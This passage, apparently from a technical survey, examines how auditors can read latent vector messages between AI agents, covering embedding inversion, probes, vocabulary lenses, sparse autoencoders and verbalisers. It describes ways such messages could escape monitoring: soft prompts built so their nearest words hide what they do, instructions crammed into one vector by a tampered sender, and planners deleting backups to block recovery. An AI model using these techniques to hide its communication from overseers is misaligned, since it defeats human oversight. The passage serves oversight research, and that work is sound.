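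Some of the 47% may be lucky guesses. Health questions often follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", and Elaasar and Lopes did not test how often their inverter would be right without the embedding. When they had a language model reword the general instructions, recovery fell from 25% to 20%. An unusual message should therefore be harder to recover than a routine one. This is a problem for auditors, who most want to read the unusual messages.

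She may also need to recover strings that have little meaning, such as file names or access keys. Seputis and colleagues tested vec2text on leaked passwords, using two encoders. With one encoder, it recovered 36% of the weak passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the strong ones. It recovered none with the other.

Small errors in the vector make the text much harder to recover. Morris and colleagues proposed adding random noise to embeddings as a defence, and Seputis and colleagues confirmed that a small amount sharply reduces recovery while leaving search usable. Rounding the numbers to 8 bits also works, and on one collection of arguments it cut the BLEU score from 59 to 19 with no loss in search quality. So a vector can still serve its intended use after losing the fine detail that inversion relies on.

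The attacker's check on each guess is also limited, because a guess can have an embedding close to the target without matching the original text. On passages of about 81 tokens, vec2text's final guesses had embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, but only 8% of them matched the original text. In Frias's audit, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96. An auditor who has a guess with a similarity of 0.99 can be fairly sure of the topic, but not of whether the original text contains a negation.

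### Inversion without a trained inverter

Vec2text needs a new inverter and corrector for every encoder. Elaasar and Lopes spent 32 to 62 hours on five graphics processors for each one. ZSinvert, the method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), doesn't need new models for each encoder. It uses an ordinary language model to generate candidate texts and the encoder to select among them.

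ZSinvert first prompts a language model with "tell me a story". At each position, the model proposes its 30 most likely next tokens for each of up to 30 partial texts. The encoder embeds the extended texts, and the search keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. This produces an imprecise text on roughly the right subject. The search then starts again with a prompt asking for a sentence similar to that text. Finally, a small correction model uses the attempts so far to predict the original. The last two stages then repeat.

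The correction model never receives the target embedding. Zhang and colleagues trained it in ten minutes on attempts to invert a single encoder, and it improved the results for three other encoders. For GTR-base, it raised the text's word overlap with the original from 32 to 54 on a scale of 100. But it lowered the cosine similarity between the text's embedding and the target from 0.94 to 0.87, so the text with the closer embedding was the less accurate reconstruction.

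ZSinvert takes about 90 seconds per text on one processor, and Zhang and colleagues report that it still works with noise at a level that hinders vec2text, but its output is much rougher. An employee of the energy company Enron wrote in an email, "I'm so excited about that picture making money!" ZSinvert returned "yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!", after opening with a "Congratulations" that was not in the original. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether such reconstructions leaked any information about the email, and it answered yes for over 80% of them with every encoder. This test makes sense for a thief, who gains from any leak, but an auditor needs to know who did what, and often can't tell that from the right nouns in a jumbled order.

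Both methods require the attacker to run the encoder on guesses. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which works on vectors from an encoder that the attacker can't identify or run. It learns to translate them into the embeddings of a known encoder, without any paired embeddings of the same text. Its networks map embeddings from each encoder into a shared space, and from there into the other encoder's space. Training rewards translations that resemble real embeddings from the known encoder, that yield the original vector when translated back, and that preserve the distances between texts. The best translations had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the known encoder's own embeddings of the same texts, and inversion methods could then extract some information about the documents.

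This would help an auditor who had recorded messages from a model she couldn't run. But vec2vec needs a large collection of vectors. It also relies on the resemblance between models that process human text, and latent communication may not preserve that resemblance.

### A theorem about exact recovery

These methods recover text approximately, which leaves open whether the missing words are still in the vector at all. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for the activations of standard language models they are. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write r(s) for a model's final activation at the last token of prompt s. With probability one over the random weights from which training starts,

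s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof concerns the weights for which two fixed prompts produce the same activations. The distance between the activations is a very smooth function of the weights, since the model is built from operations such as multiplication and exponentials. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of giving them the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that this probability is still zero after a finite number of ordinary training steps. There are finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

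The result depends on several premises, and three of them matter most to an auditor.

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt produced the activation, but finding that prompt requires running the same model, with the same weights, on candidate prompts. An auditor who doesn't know which model sent the vector can't use the theorem to recover the prompt.

**A discrete prompt.** Each input must be a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. That leaves a finite number of possible inputs, which the proof compares in pairs.

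The theorem treats activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. A token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 can carry about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of around 3,900 tokens than distinct activations. Since the model accepts prompts of over 100,000 tokens, some different prompts must produce the same activation.

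This counting argument doesn't show that any two sensible prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They also found none after rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits.

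The SIPIT algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time. It uses the fact that an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The algorithm runs the model on each possible first token and finds that only "a" reproduces the first activation. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the second. Trying every prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V would take V^T trials. SIPIT takes at most T × V, and usually far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

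On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, including some random strings, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. Recovery still succeeds when the activations contain some error, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidate tokens.

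SIPIT needs the activation at every position, which some messages don't include. Interlat's full-length message contains one state for each token of the sender's plan, so an auditor could try SIPIT on it if she also had the adapter's input and everything the sender read before writing the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaked KV caches as another natural use, which would cover the prompt portion of a LatentMAS message. Ramesh and Li's message is a single activation. The theorem implies that this activation identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. Trying every possible ten-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 10^51 runs.

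*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) objects to calling the models "invertible". In strict mathematical terms, an invertible function must be one-to-one and reach every possible output. Attention, normalisation and other parts of a transformer, the standard design for language models, fail this test when their inputs can be any vectors. In that case, an input that reproduces the model's output may look nothing like the original. The paper accepts that language models are invertible when their inputs are restricted, so the two results are compatible, but latent communication often removes that restriction.

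### Vectors that never came from a prompt

A model can accept only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Almost none of the vectors in that space come from a prompt. The theorem shows that different prompts produce different points, but it doesn't assign a text to any other vector.

SIPIT doesn't apply to several kinds of message vector. A LatentMAS sender's latent steps have no tokens at their positions, so there is no correct token for SIPIT to find when it tries the vocabulary there. Interlat's compressed messages and CIPHER's averages have the same problem.

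The sender computes its latent steps from a prompt, so different prompts probably still lead to different messages, although the published theorem doesn't cover this. An auditor who had the prompt could rerun the sender to check that the recorded message was genuine. But she would still know only what the sender had read, not what it had worked out. For example, the prompt might be a question about which of two servers to shut down, with the answer only in the latent steps.

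A trained decoder will produce text even for a vector that never had a source text. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to read embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts, which average 304 tokens. When they embedded the model's reconstructions, the average cosine similarity to the embeddings of the originals was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for a version of vec2text that they had trained further on the same abstracts. They then gave the model vectors that came from no abstract, such as points between the embeddings of two trials, and it wrote plausible descriptions of trials that nobody had run. This was one of their aims, since they hoped to generate new ideas. But it means an auditor who gets plausible text from a decoder can't conclude that the vector ever had a source text.

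### Two mixtures, one vector

CIPHER's messages allow a simpler test of whether a vector determines its content, because each one is a weighted average of token embeddings. Suppose that the embeddings have two numbers each and the vocabulary has three tokens:

- "approve" = (1, 0)
- "reject" = (0, 1)
- "defer" = (0.5, 0.5)

A sender that gives weight 0.6 to "approve" and 0.4 to "reject" sends

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)

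A sender that gives weight 0.2 to "approve" and 0.8 to "defer" sends

0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.6, 0.4)

The first sender splits its weight between approving and rejecting. The second puts most of its weight on deferring the decision and none on rejecting. Their messages are identical, so neither the receiver nor any decoder can tell the senders apart from the vector alone. Any weights of the form (0.6 − t/2, 0.4 − t/2, t) on approving, rejecting and deferring, with t between 0 and 0.8, give the same vector.

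This example depends on "defer" lying exactly halfway between the other two tokens. If it lay off the line between them, the three tokens would form a triangle, and each point inside would correspond to only one mixture. A fourth token would bring the ambiguity back. In general, a mixture of V tokens has V unknown weights. A vector of d numbers gives d equations, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives one more. If V is greater than d + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so a mixture whose weights are all above zero, as softmax weights always are, can change without changing the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture has 128,256 weights and 4,097 equations, which leaves at least 124,159 independent directions for such changes.

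A sparse mixture, which uses only a few tokens, can sometimes be recovered from its vector. Suppose the auditor knows that the sender used at most k tokens, and that no embedding in any group of 2k is a weighted sum of the others. Then only one such mixture fits the vector. If two did, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k embeddings that added up to zero, which the assumption rules out. In the toy vocabulary this works for single tokens but fails for pairs, because "defer" is itself a sum of the other two. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, so much larger mixtures can be recovered. If a sender kept only its ten most likely tokens, the mixture would probably be recoverable, although rounding could still confuse tokens with nearly identical embeddings.

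Knowing how the sender computed the weights can also make it possible to recover them from the vector. CIPHER computes its weights by passing one activation through the output matrix, so they can't take arbitrary values. Some models, mostly small ones, use the same table for their token embeddings and their output matrix. For these models, exactly one set of softmax weights is consistent with each vector, if the values are exact. In the toy example, the weights are about 0.44 for "approve", 0.24 for "reject" and 0.32 for "defer". Larger models usually keep two separate tables, so more than one set of weights may fit the same vector.

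### How much text fits in one vector

A vector that didn't come from a prompt can still hold a long, specific text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one extra vector in front of a passage, where a token's embedding would go. They adjusted the vector's numbers step by step until an ordinary language model, with its weights unchanged, predicted the passage correctly from it. The model can then write out the text from that vector alone.

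Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens, roughly three printed pages, from a vector. Kuratov and colleagues counted a passage as reproduced only if the model got over 99% of its tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens at each step. The limit was 512 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M, an older and smaller model. Results were almost the same for stories published after the models' release as for old books, so the models weren't just recalling their training data. Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 792 tokens of random words, where knowledge of English is little help.

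The limit depends on how unpredictable the text is, not on its length. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about a passage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reductions for book passages and random words were within about 7% of each other, although the book passages were twice as long. A model can perfectly reproduce a text if its total uncertainty about the text is below the model's limit.

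These are measurements of capacity, unlike the 40,000-bit figures quoted in papers on latent communication, and they are well below the vector's storage size. On average, the vector let Llama-3.1-8B correctly predict about 1,100 more book tokens than it could without the vector, while the 65,536 bits used to store the vector could in principle identify about 3,900 tokens.

An auditor should worry about this result even though no model sent these vectors. Kuratov and colleagues had to optimise each vector separately for its text, which takes far more computation than producing an ordinary message. But a sender, or someone who had tampered with its software, could use the same procedure to put pages of instructions into one vector. The auditor would have an advantage over the vec2text attacker because the text is encoded for a particular model to read, so she could inject the vector into that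 model and let it write out the text. She would have to know which model to use and whether it needed a prompt to start writing.

### Hiding the source text on purpose

Designers can also make a message harder to invert. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) aims to do this for systems, such as LatentMAS, in which models pass each other KV caches. Each model has a task and some private input, such as a user's personal details. Somebody who obtains the caches could reconstruct that input.

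Asif and colleagues trained two networks against each other. A decoder tries to reconstruct the private input from the caches. A second network changes the caches before they leave the sender, and its training minimises

L_task − β L_rec

where L_task is the error on the task, L_rec is the decoder's reconstruction error, and β sets how much protection counts against usefulness. In effect, the second network looks for changes that ruin the reconstruction and leave the task alone.

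The results for unprotected caches are some of the best evidence that inversion works on real messages between models. With four copies of Qwen3-4B on the PrivacyLens privacy tests, the decoder recovered the private input in 87% of cases, as judged by a language model that compared the meaning of the recovered and original texts. LCGuard reduced this rate to 22%, while task accuracy fell from 72% to 71% and a score for the helpfulness of the answers fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding random noise to the caches instead reduced the rate to 33% but lowered helpfulness to 0.29. Training the models to keep secrets out of their written answers only reduced the rate to 85%, because it did not change the caches.

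Protecting the caches slows the exchange modestly. Exchanging raw caches took 24% as long as exchanging text, and exchanging protected caches took 28%. Stronger protection reduces helpfulness more. In one series of tests, raising β from 0.5 to 2 cut the attack's success rate from 27% to 20%, but helpfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.54.

How well this protection works depends on the attacker. When Asif and colleagues replaced a simple decoder with a larger one, the attack's success rate against LCGuard rose from 29% to 37%, and the larger decoder still had only four layers. LCGuard also works by adding a correction to the original keys and values, so an attacker who knew the network's weights might be able to undo part of the change. The experiments did not test this. LCGuard also makes it harder for an auditor to reconstruct a sender's input, because the auditor is in the same position as the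 attacker.

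## Reading chosen properties with probes and vocabulary projections

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know one thing about a message, such as whether it contains an order or concerns the backups. Such questions make sense even for a vector that has no source text. The usual tool for answering them is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from an activation.

### A linear probe

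Suppose the auditor has 2,000 message vectors and knows which are orders and which are reports. For a vector h, a linear probe computes

P(order | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum w·h + b into a probability. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of an order is 0.82. For more than two labels, the probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has one row of weights per label.

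Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Training does not change the language models. The auditor then scores the probe on labelled vectors held out from training.

A linear probe can separate two classes only if a flat boundary divides them. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, can also learn curved boundaries, which makes a good score from an MLP harder to interpret.

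### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that applied wherever the word occurred, so every "backup" might be labelled an adverb. No rule of grammar predicted these labels, so the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its label.

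Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large MLP also predicts randomly assigned labels well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are slightly more accurate on the first layer because they can identify each word more easily from it.

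They also point out that if a representation loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. The injectivity theorem implies that an activation almost certainly determines its whole prompt, so a large enough probe could learn any property of the prompt, including ones the sender never worked out. A simple, selective probe gives the auditor more information, because it shows that the property is easy to read off the vector.

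*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the activations come from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their effects.

Some probes pass the test easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the real probes for a bracket-matching task were right every time, while control probes were right about 24% of the time, no better than guessing from the position in the sequence.

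### Probes on messages between agents

Most probing research concerns single models, but *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses a system of four agents that exchange hidden states. The agents worked on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and programming. Linear probes could identify almost perfectly which task a hidden state came from, and the agent's role was just as identifiable from the hidden states.

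These results are less useful to an auditor than they sound, because a system's operator already knows the task and which agent is the planner. If each agent has its own role instructions, as in LatentMAS, the wording of those instructions may be enough to reveal the role.

The hidden states also contained information about whether the answer would be correct, most clearly in the middle layers. The signal was just as strong in a single model working alone. According to the abstract, it comes from the underlying model and not from the agents' collaboration. An auditor might still use it to identify messages from a sender that is about to get something wrong, but it isn't evidence that the agents had learned to tell each other how reliable they were.

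*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined messages from models that had trained together. In this system, each agent sends six vectors containing its reasoning, followed by a short written conclusion. The researchers took the last vectors from five sets of questions and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, which accounted for 70.5% of the variation. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each subject, although nobody had given the models subject labels.

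Mou and colleagues conclude that the vectors are organised by meaning rather than surface form. The plot can't establish this, because questions on different subjects also use different words. The plot also isn't a probe, so there is no score on held-out vectors to compare with a control. At best, an auditor can learn from it that a message is about medicine, but not what it says about medicine. Mou and colleagues list the vectors' opacity as a limitation.

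### Reading a vector as a list of words

Vocabulary projection needs no labelled examples, because it uses the model's own output matrix, W. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies W to an activation h from a layer before the last:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output step. The auditor then looks at the tokens with the highest probabilities.

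Earlier layers may arrange information differently from the last one, in which case the logit lens gives poor results. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this by training a small translation for each layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(Ah + c))

The training chooses the matrix A and the vector c to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final probabilities to the lens's.

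These methods suit some types of message better than others. Interlat's full-length message contains the sender's last-layer states, and projecting them onto the vocabulary before the adapter changes them gives the exact probabilities from which the sender picked each word. Ramesh and Li's message comes from an inner layer, where a tuned lens might help. Neither direct projection nor a tuned lens applies directly to the keys and values in a KV cache, because both methods use the output matrix, which takes hidden states as input.

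Both lenses also show what the model is likely to write next, which can differ from what the activation contains. After "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens," a likely next word is "and" or "where". A lens might rank these words highest even though the activation contains enough information for a receiver to name the country.

Keeping only the top word for each vector loses still more information, because different sets of hidden states can produce the same tokens, as *StateBridge* (2026) notes of text messages. Keeping the top ten words and their probabilities loses less, but the list still doesn't show how the words relate grammatically. For example, "delete", "backups" and "email" could come from an order about email backups or from a summary of somebody's inbox.

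### Arithmetic in the latent steps

Vocabulary projection has worked well on some models that reason in vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, in which a model feeds its last hidden state back as its next input, much as LatentMAS does. These vectors stay within one model, but they closely resemble a LatentMAS message.

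In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The correct solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The projection of the first latent vector had "3" and "10" near the top, and the second had "30" first. The fourth had "5" and "8" near the top, the fifth had "40" first, and the seventh had "70".

Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the search. Their program worked backwards from the answer through a known solution and checked whether the numbers needed for each step appeared among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. Depending on the model, it found a complete solution for up to 65–93% of the problems the model had answered correctly.

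This result is much better than the opacity of the vectors would suggest, but the search began with a solution, which an auditor usually doesn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also tried a method that proposes steps and tests them by changing the question. For instance, if the question is changed so that Carmen solved four crosswords, the "30" should become a "40". This method found a verified solution for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones, so an auditor could read the reasoning mainly when the answer was correct.

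Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps one at a time with vectors, which may be why the vectors are so readable. LatentMAS has no such training.

Researchers disagree about how far the results extend. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) argues that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps. It compared averaged groups of latent vectors with vectors for the written steps and found that the two had similar geometry, and that a linear map could recover the steps' vectors with high cosine similarity. This is weak support for "faithful", because Frias's reversed instructions also had high similarity to the originals.

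*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on calculations where every intermediate value was known. On short calculations, probes and the logit lens found the intermediate values in the latent vectors. On longer and harder ones, the model kept only some of the later values, or its latent steps no longer showed step-by-step reasoning. Results on easy problems are therefore a poor guide to how readable the vectors will be on hard ones.

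### When the nearest words name a different task

A vector can have clear nearest words that don't match what it does. The classic demonstration uses soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed before a model's input, where written instructions would go. Training adjusts these vectors, but not the model's weights, until the model does a task well. A soft prompt enters a model in the same way as a CIPHER or Interlat message, but it doesn't come from a sender.

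Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to do one task while their nearest words stated something unrelated. They chose a text t of L tokens, with embeddings E(t), and looked for the prompt p that minimised

error(p) + γ ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

where error(p) measures mistakes on the task and γ, usually 0.01, sets how closely the prompt must stay to the text. They used five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and judging whether a film review was positive. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

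With GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), the nearest words usually matched the chosen text almost exactly, and accuracy was about 2% or less below that of soft prompts that could take any value. The nearest words to one prompt were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, but the prompt made the model sort news articles with 89.2% accuracy. The nearest words to another were computer code, and that prompt made the model rate film reviews.

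Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that correctly described the task. Prompts with these texts did no better than those with irrelevant texts, and the average loss was about 1.5% in both cases. So the words nearest to a prompt had almost no connection with what the prompt did.

Two facts help explain this. First, a whole region of vectors has the same nearest word, which Khashabi and colleagues defined as the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. In the toy vocabulary from the CIPHER example, with "approve" at (1, 0), "reject" at (0, 1) and "defer" at (0.5, 0.5), every vector whose first number is larger than its second maps to "approve". No vector has "defer" as its only nearest word, and even the embedding of "defer" produces a three-way tie. Second, a deep network can turn small differences between input vectors into large differences in output. Both facts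 suggest that larger models won't solve the problem, and in this experiment they made it worse. The loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest.

Very short prompts were harder to disguise. Prompts of four tokens overlapped with the chosen text by less than 60%, while prompts of 14 tokens or more could match it almost completely.

These soft prompts were built deliberately, so they are limited evidence about ordinary messages. Khashabi and colleagues were mainly worried about deliberate deception. In their example, a company sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers the harmless words nearest to it, but the prompt discriminates against a minority. Someone who controlled a sender's training could try the same with its messages.

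A vector's nearest words are usually nonsense, even when nobody has deliberately disguised it. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports this for soft prompts, and that giving the model those words instead of the vectors loses all the improvement the vectors gave. An auditor can run the same check by sending the receiver the nearest words and seeing whether it behaves as it did with the vectors. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reviews the work since 2021 and reports that when methods try to make soft prompts readable, the more readable prompts tend to do the task less well. It proposes a trained translator instead, an approach related to the verbalisers that describe activations in sentences.

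Interpreting a message by its nearest words is safer for CIPHER's low-temperature messages, because they stay very close to real tokens' embeddings. Nearest words become weaker evidence of a message's meaning as training gains more freedom to shape the message.

### Breaking a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a chosen property or a fixed vocabulary of words. It learns its own list of features and describes each vector x as a sum of a few of them:

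fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the total strength of the features, so most features are zero for any one vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper version of work from 2024, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *SONAR SAEs* (Pochinkov and Darmawan, 2025) applied it to sentence embeddings, using an SAE that takes 1,024 numbers as input and has 131,072 features, about 64 of which are active at a time.

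The features come without names, so researchers usually have a language model read texts that strongly activate a feature and write a label for it, as *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. Another language model can then try to predict the feature's strength from the label, and the label is scored on how accurate those predictions are. A latent step has no text of its own, so the labelling model would have to work from the prompts that led to it.

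A feature's label may not match the text that activates it. A feature labeled "deletion" may fail to activate on some deletions because a narrower feature covers them. Other features activate on so much text that no short label fits, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these features have a function in the model and are not just noise from training. Even with perfect labels, the auditor gets only a list of concepts, which is the same problem Chalmers raises with *kill* and *humans*. For example, features for "delete", "backups" and "negation" don't show what the negation applies to.

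Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, fitted an SAE to real messages between two models. Each message contained 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers. Keeping only four features per vector made the messages 128 times smaller, while average accuracy on seven tests went from 49.85% to 49.77%. Only 50 of the SAE's 4,096 features were ever active, and almost the same features were used for every task.

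Wu and Zhu warn against interpreting the features as a language of 50 words, though such a language would be very useful to an auditor. The small number of features may mean that the SAE's training collapsed, or that the messages vary in only a few directions. Only 18 of the 1,026 positions carried meaningful content, and sending just those at lower precision would save almost as much space. Wu and Zhu also didn't label the features. If the same features are active in mathematics, medicine and programming, an auditor could learn little about a message from a list of active features, and would have to learn what their strengths and positions mean.

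*Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) compared sending a concept between models as full activations, as the activations' SAE features, and as text. A probe identified the concept with 99.4% accuracy from the SAE features and 80.4% from text. The SAE features took up 28 times less space than the activations. When Wenzel turned activations into text and back, different features replaced 88% of the original ones.

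The 19-point gap in probe accuracy made no difference to the work that Wenzel's agents did, though it looks like strong evidence that text leaves out most of what an activation contains. When he gave agents tasks involving concepts in several languages, vectors did no better than text, and adding SAE features to a text message didn't help. He concludes that the lost features mostly concern surface form and have little to do with the task, but acknowledges that his tasks may have been too easy to need more than text.

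### Training a probe for an intent

To train a probe to detect a purpose, the auditor needs examples of messages sent for that purpose. If she wants to distinguish planners that delete backups to free disk space from planners that delete them to prevent a recovery, she could instruct a model to pursue each aim and record its messages. But the probe might then learn to detect her instructions, which a planner that formed the same aim by itself would not have received.

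The probe might also learn the sender's role. If most of the orders in her examples come from planners and most of the reports come from critics, a probe for orders can score well by identifying planners, which the four-agent study suggests is easy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for a similar problem. Its probes separated successful from failed hidden states in written reasoning, but success rates varied by position in the reasoning. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only the success rate of each position.

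The real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The auditor could run the same kind of control by shuffling the labels "order" and "report" among messages from the same role. If the real probe did no better than the one trained on shuffled labels, it would have learned only the roles.

No control can add a purpose that the auditor didn't think of. A two-label probe's probabilities always add up to 1, so if a planner deletes backups to save its operator money, the result will still be some mixture of freeing space and preventing recovery. A negative result is also weak evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when a linear probe finds nothing, the property may still be present in a nonlinear form or at an untested layer.

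Finding a property in a message with a probe doesn't show that the receiver uses it. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that removing all transfer between agents left accuracy on mathematics and science about the same or improved it. On those tasks, even a perfect probe would have described messages the receiver didn't need.

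## Translating activations into sentences

A probe detects only what the auditor trained it to detect. A verbaliser is a language model that takes in an activation and describes it in sentences, so it might report a purpose the auditor hadn't thought of. Most research on verbalisers uses activations recorded from a single model as it reads or writes ordinary text. These aren't messages between models, though some messages closely resemble them. Ramesh and Li's message, for example, is a single activation, so a method that describes activations well might also describe it.

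### Putting an activation into a prompt

The earliest verbalisers were ordinary language models with no extra training. *Patchscopes* (2024) runs a model on a source prompt and copies its activation at one token and one layer. It then runs a model on a second prompt, the target prompt, and overwrites one of the activations there with the copy. The target prompt's wording leads the model to talk about whatever is in that position. For example, it might be "Could you please tell me more about", followed by the copied activation. *SelfIE* (2024) puts the copied activation in blank positions ahead of words such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message", which the model then continues.

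The logit lens copies an inner activation straight into the same model's last layer. Ramesh and Li apply the same procedure when they overwrite the receiver's activation with the sender's, using the sender's prompt as the source and the receiver's question as the target. An auditor could therefore inject the sender's message into a copy of the receiver and replace the question with a request to describe the message.

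The copy might not give a sensible answer, because its training did not prepare it for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this a problem of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in a model's training data. The obvious remedy is to train the verbaliser on activations.

### Questions with known answers

LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a verbaliser to answer questions about a model's activations. The main difficulty is finding correct answers to train on, since nobody knows in general what an activation represents. Pan and colleagues therefore chose the answers in advance. They had a commercial language model write instructions, such as to act like a pirate, along with questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and their answers. They then collected activations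 from conversations in which the model being studied had one of these instructions to follow, and trained the verbaliser to answer the questions from those activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider mix of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and the task of predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

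An oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then ‖h‖ is 5, so the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, which gives (3, 9). This rescaling lets an oracle take activations from different layers without adjustment, but it discards the length of v. If that length carries part of a message's meaning, an oracle that reads one vector can't recover that part.

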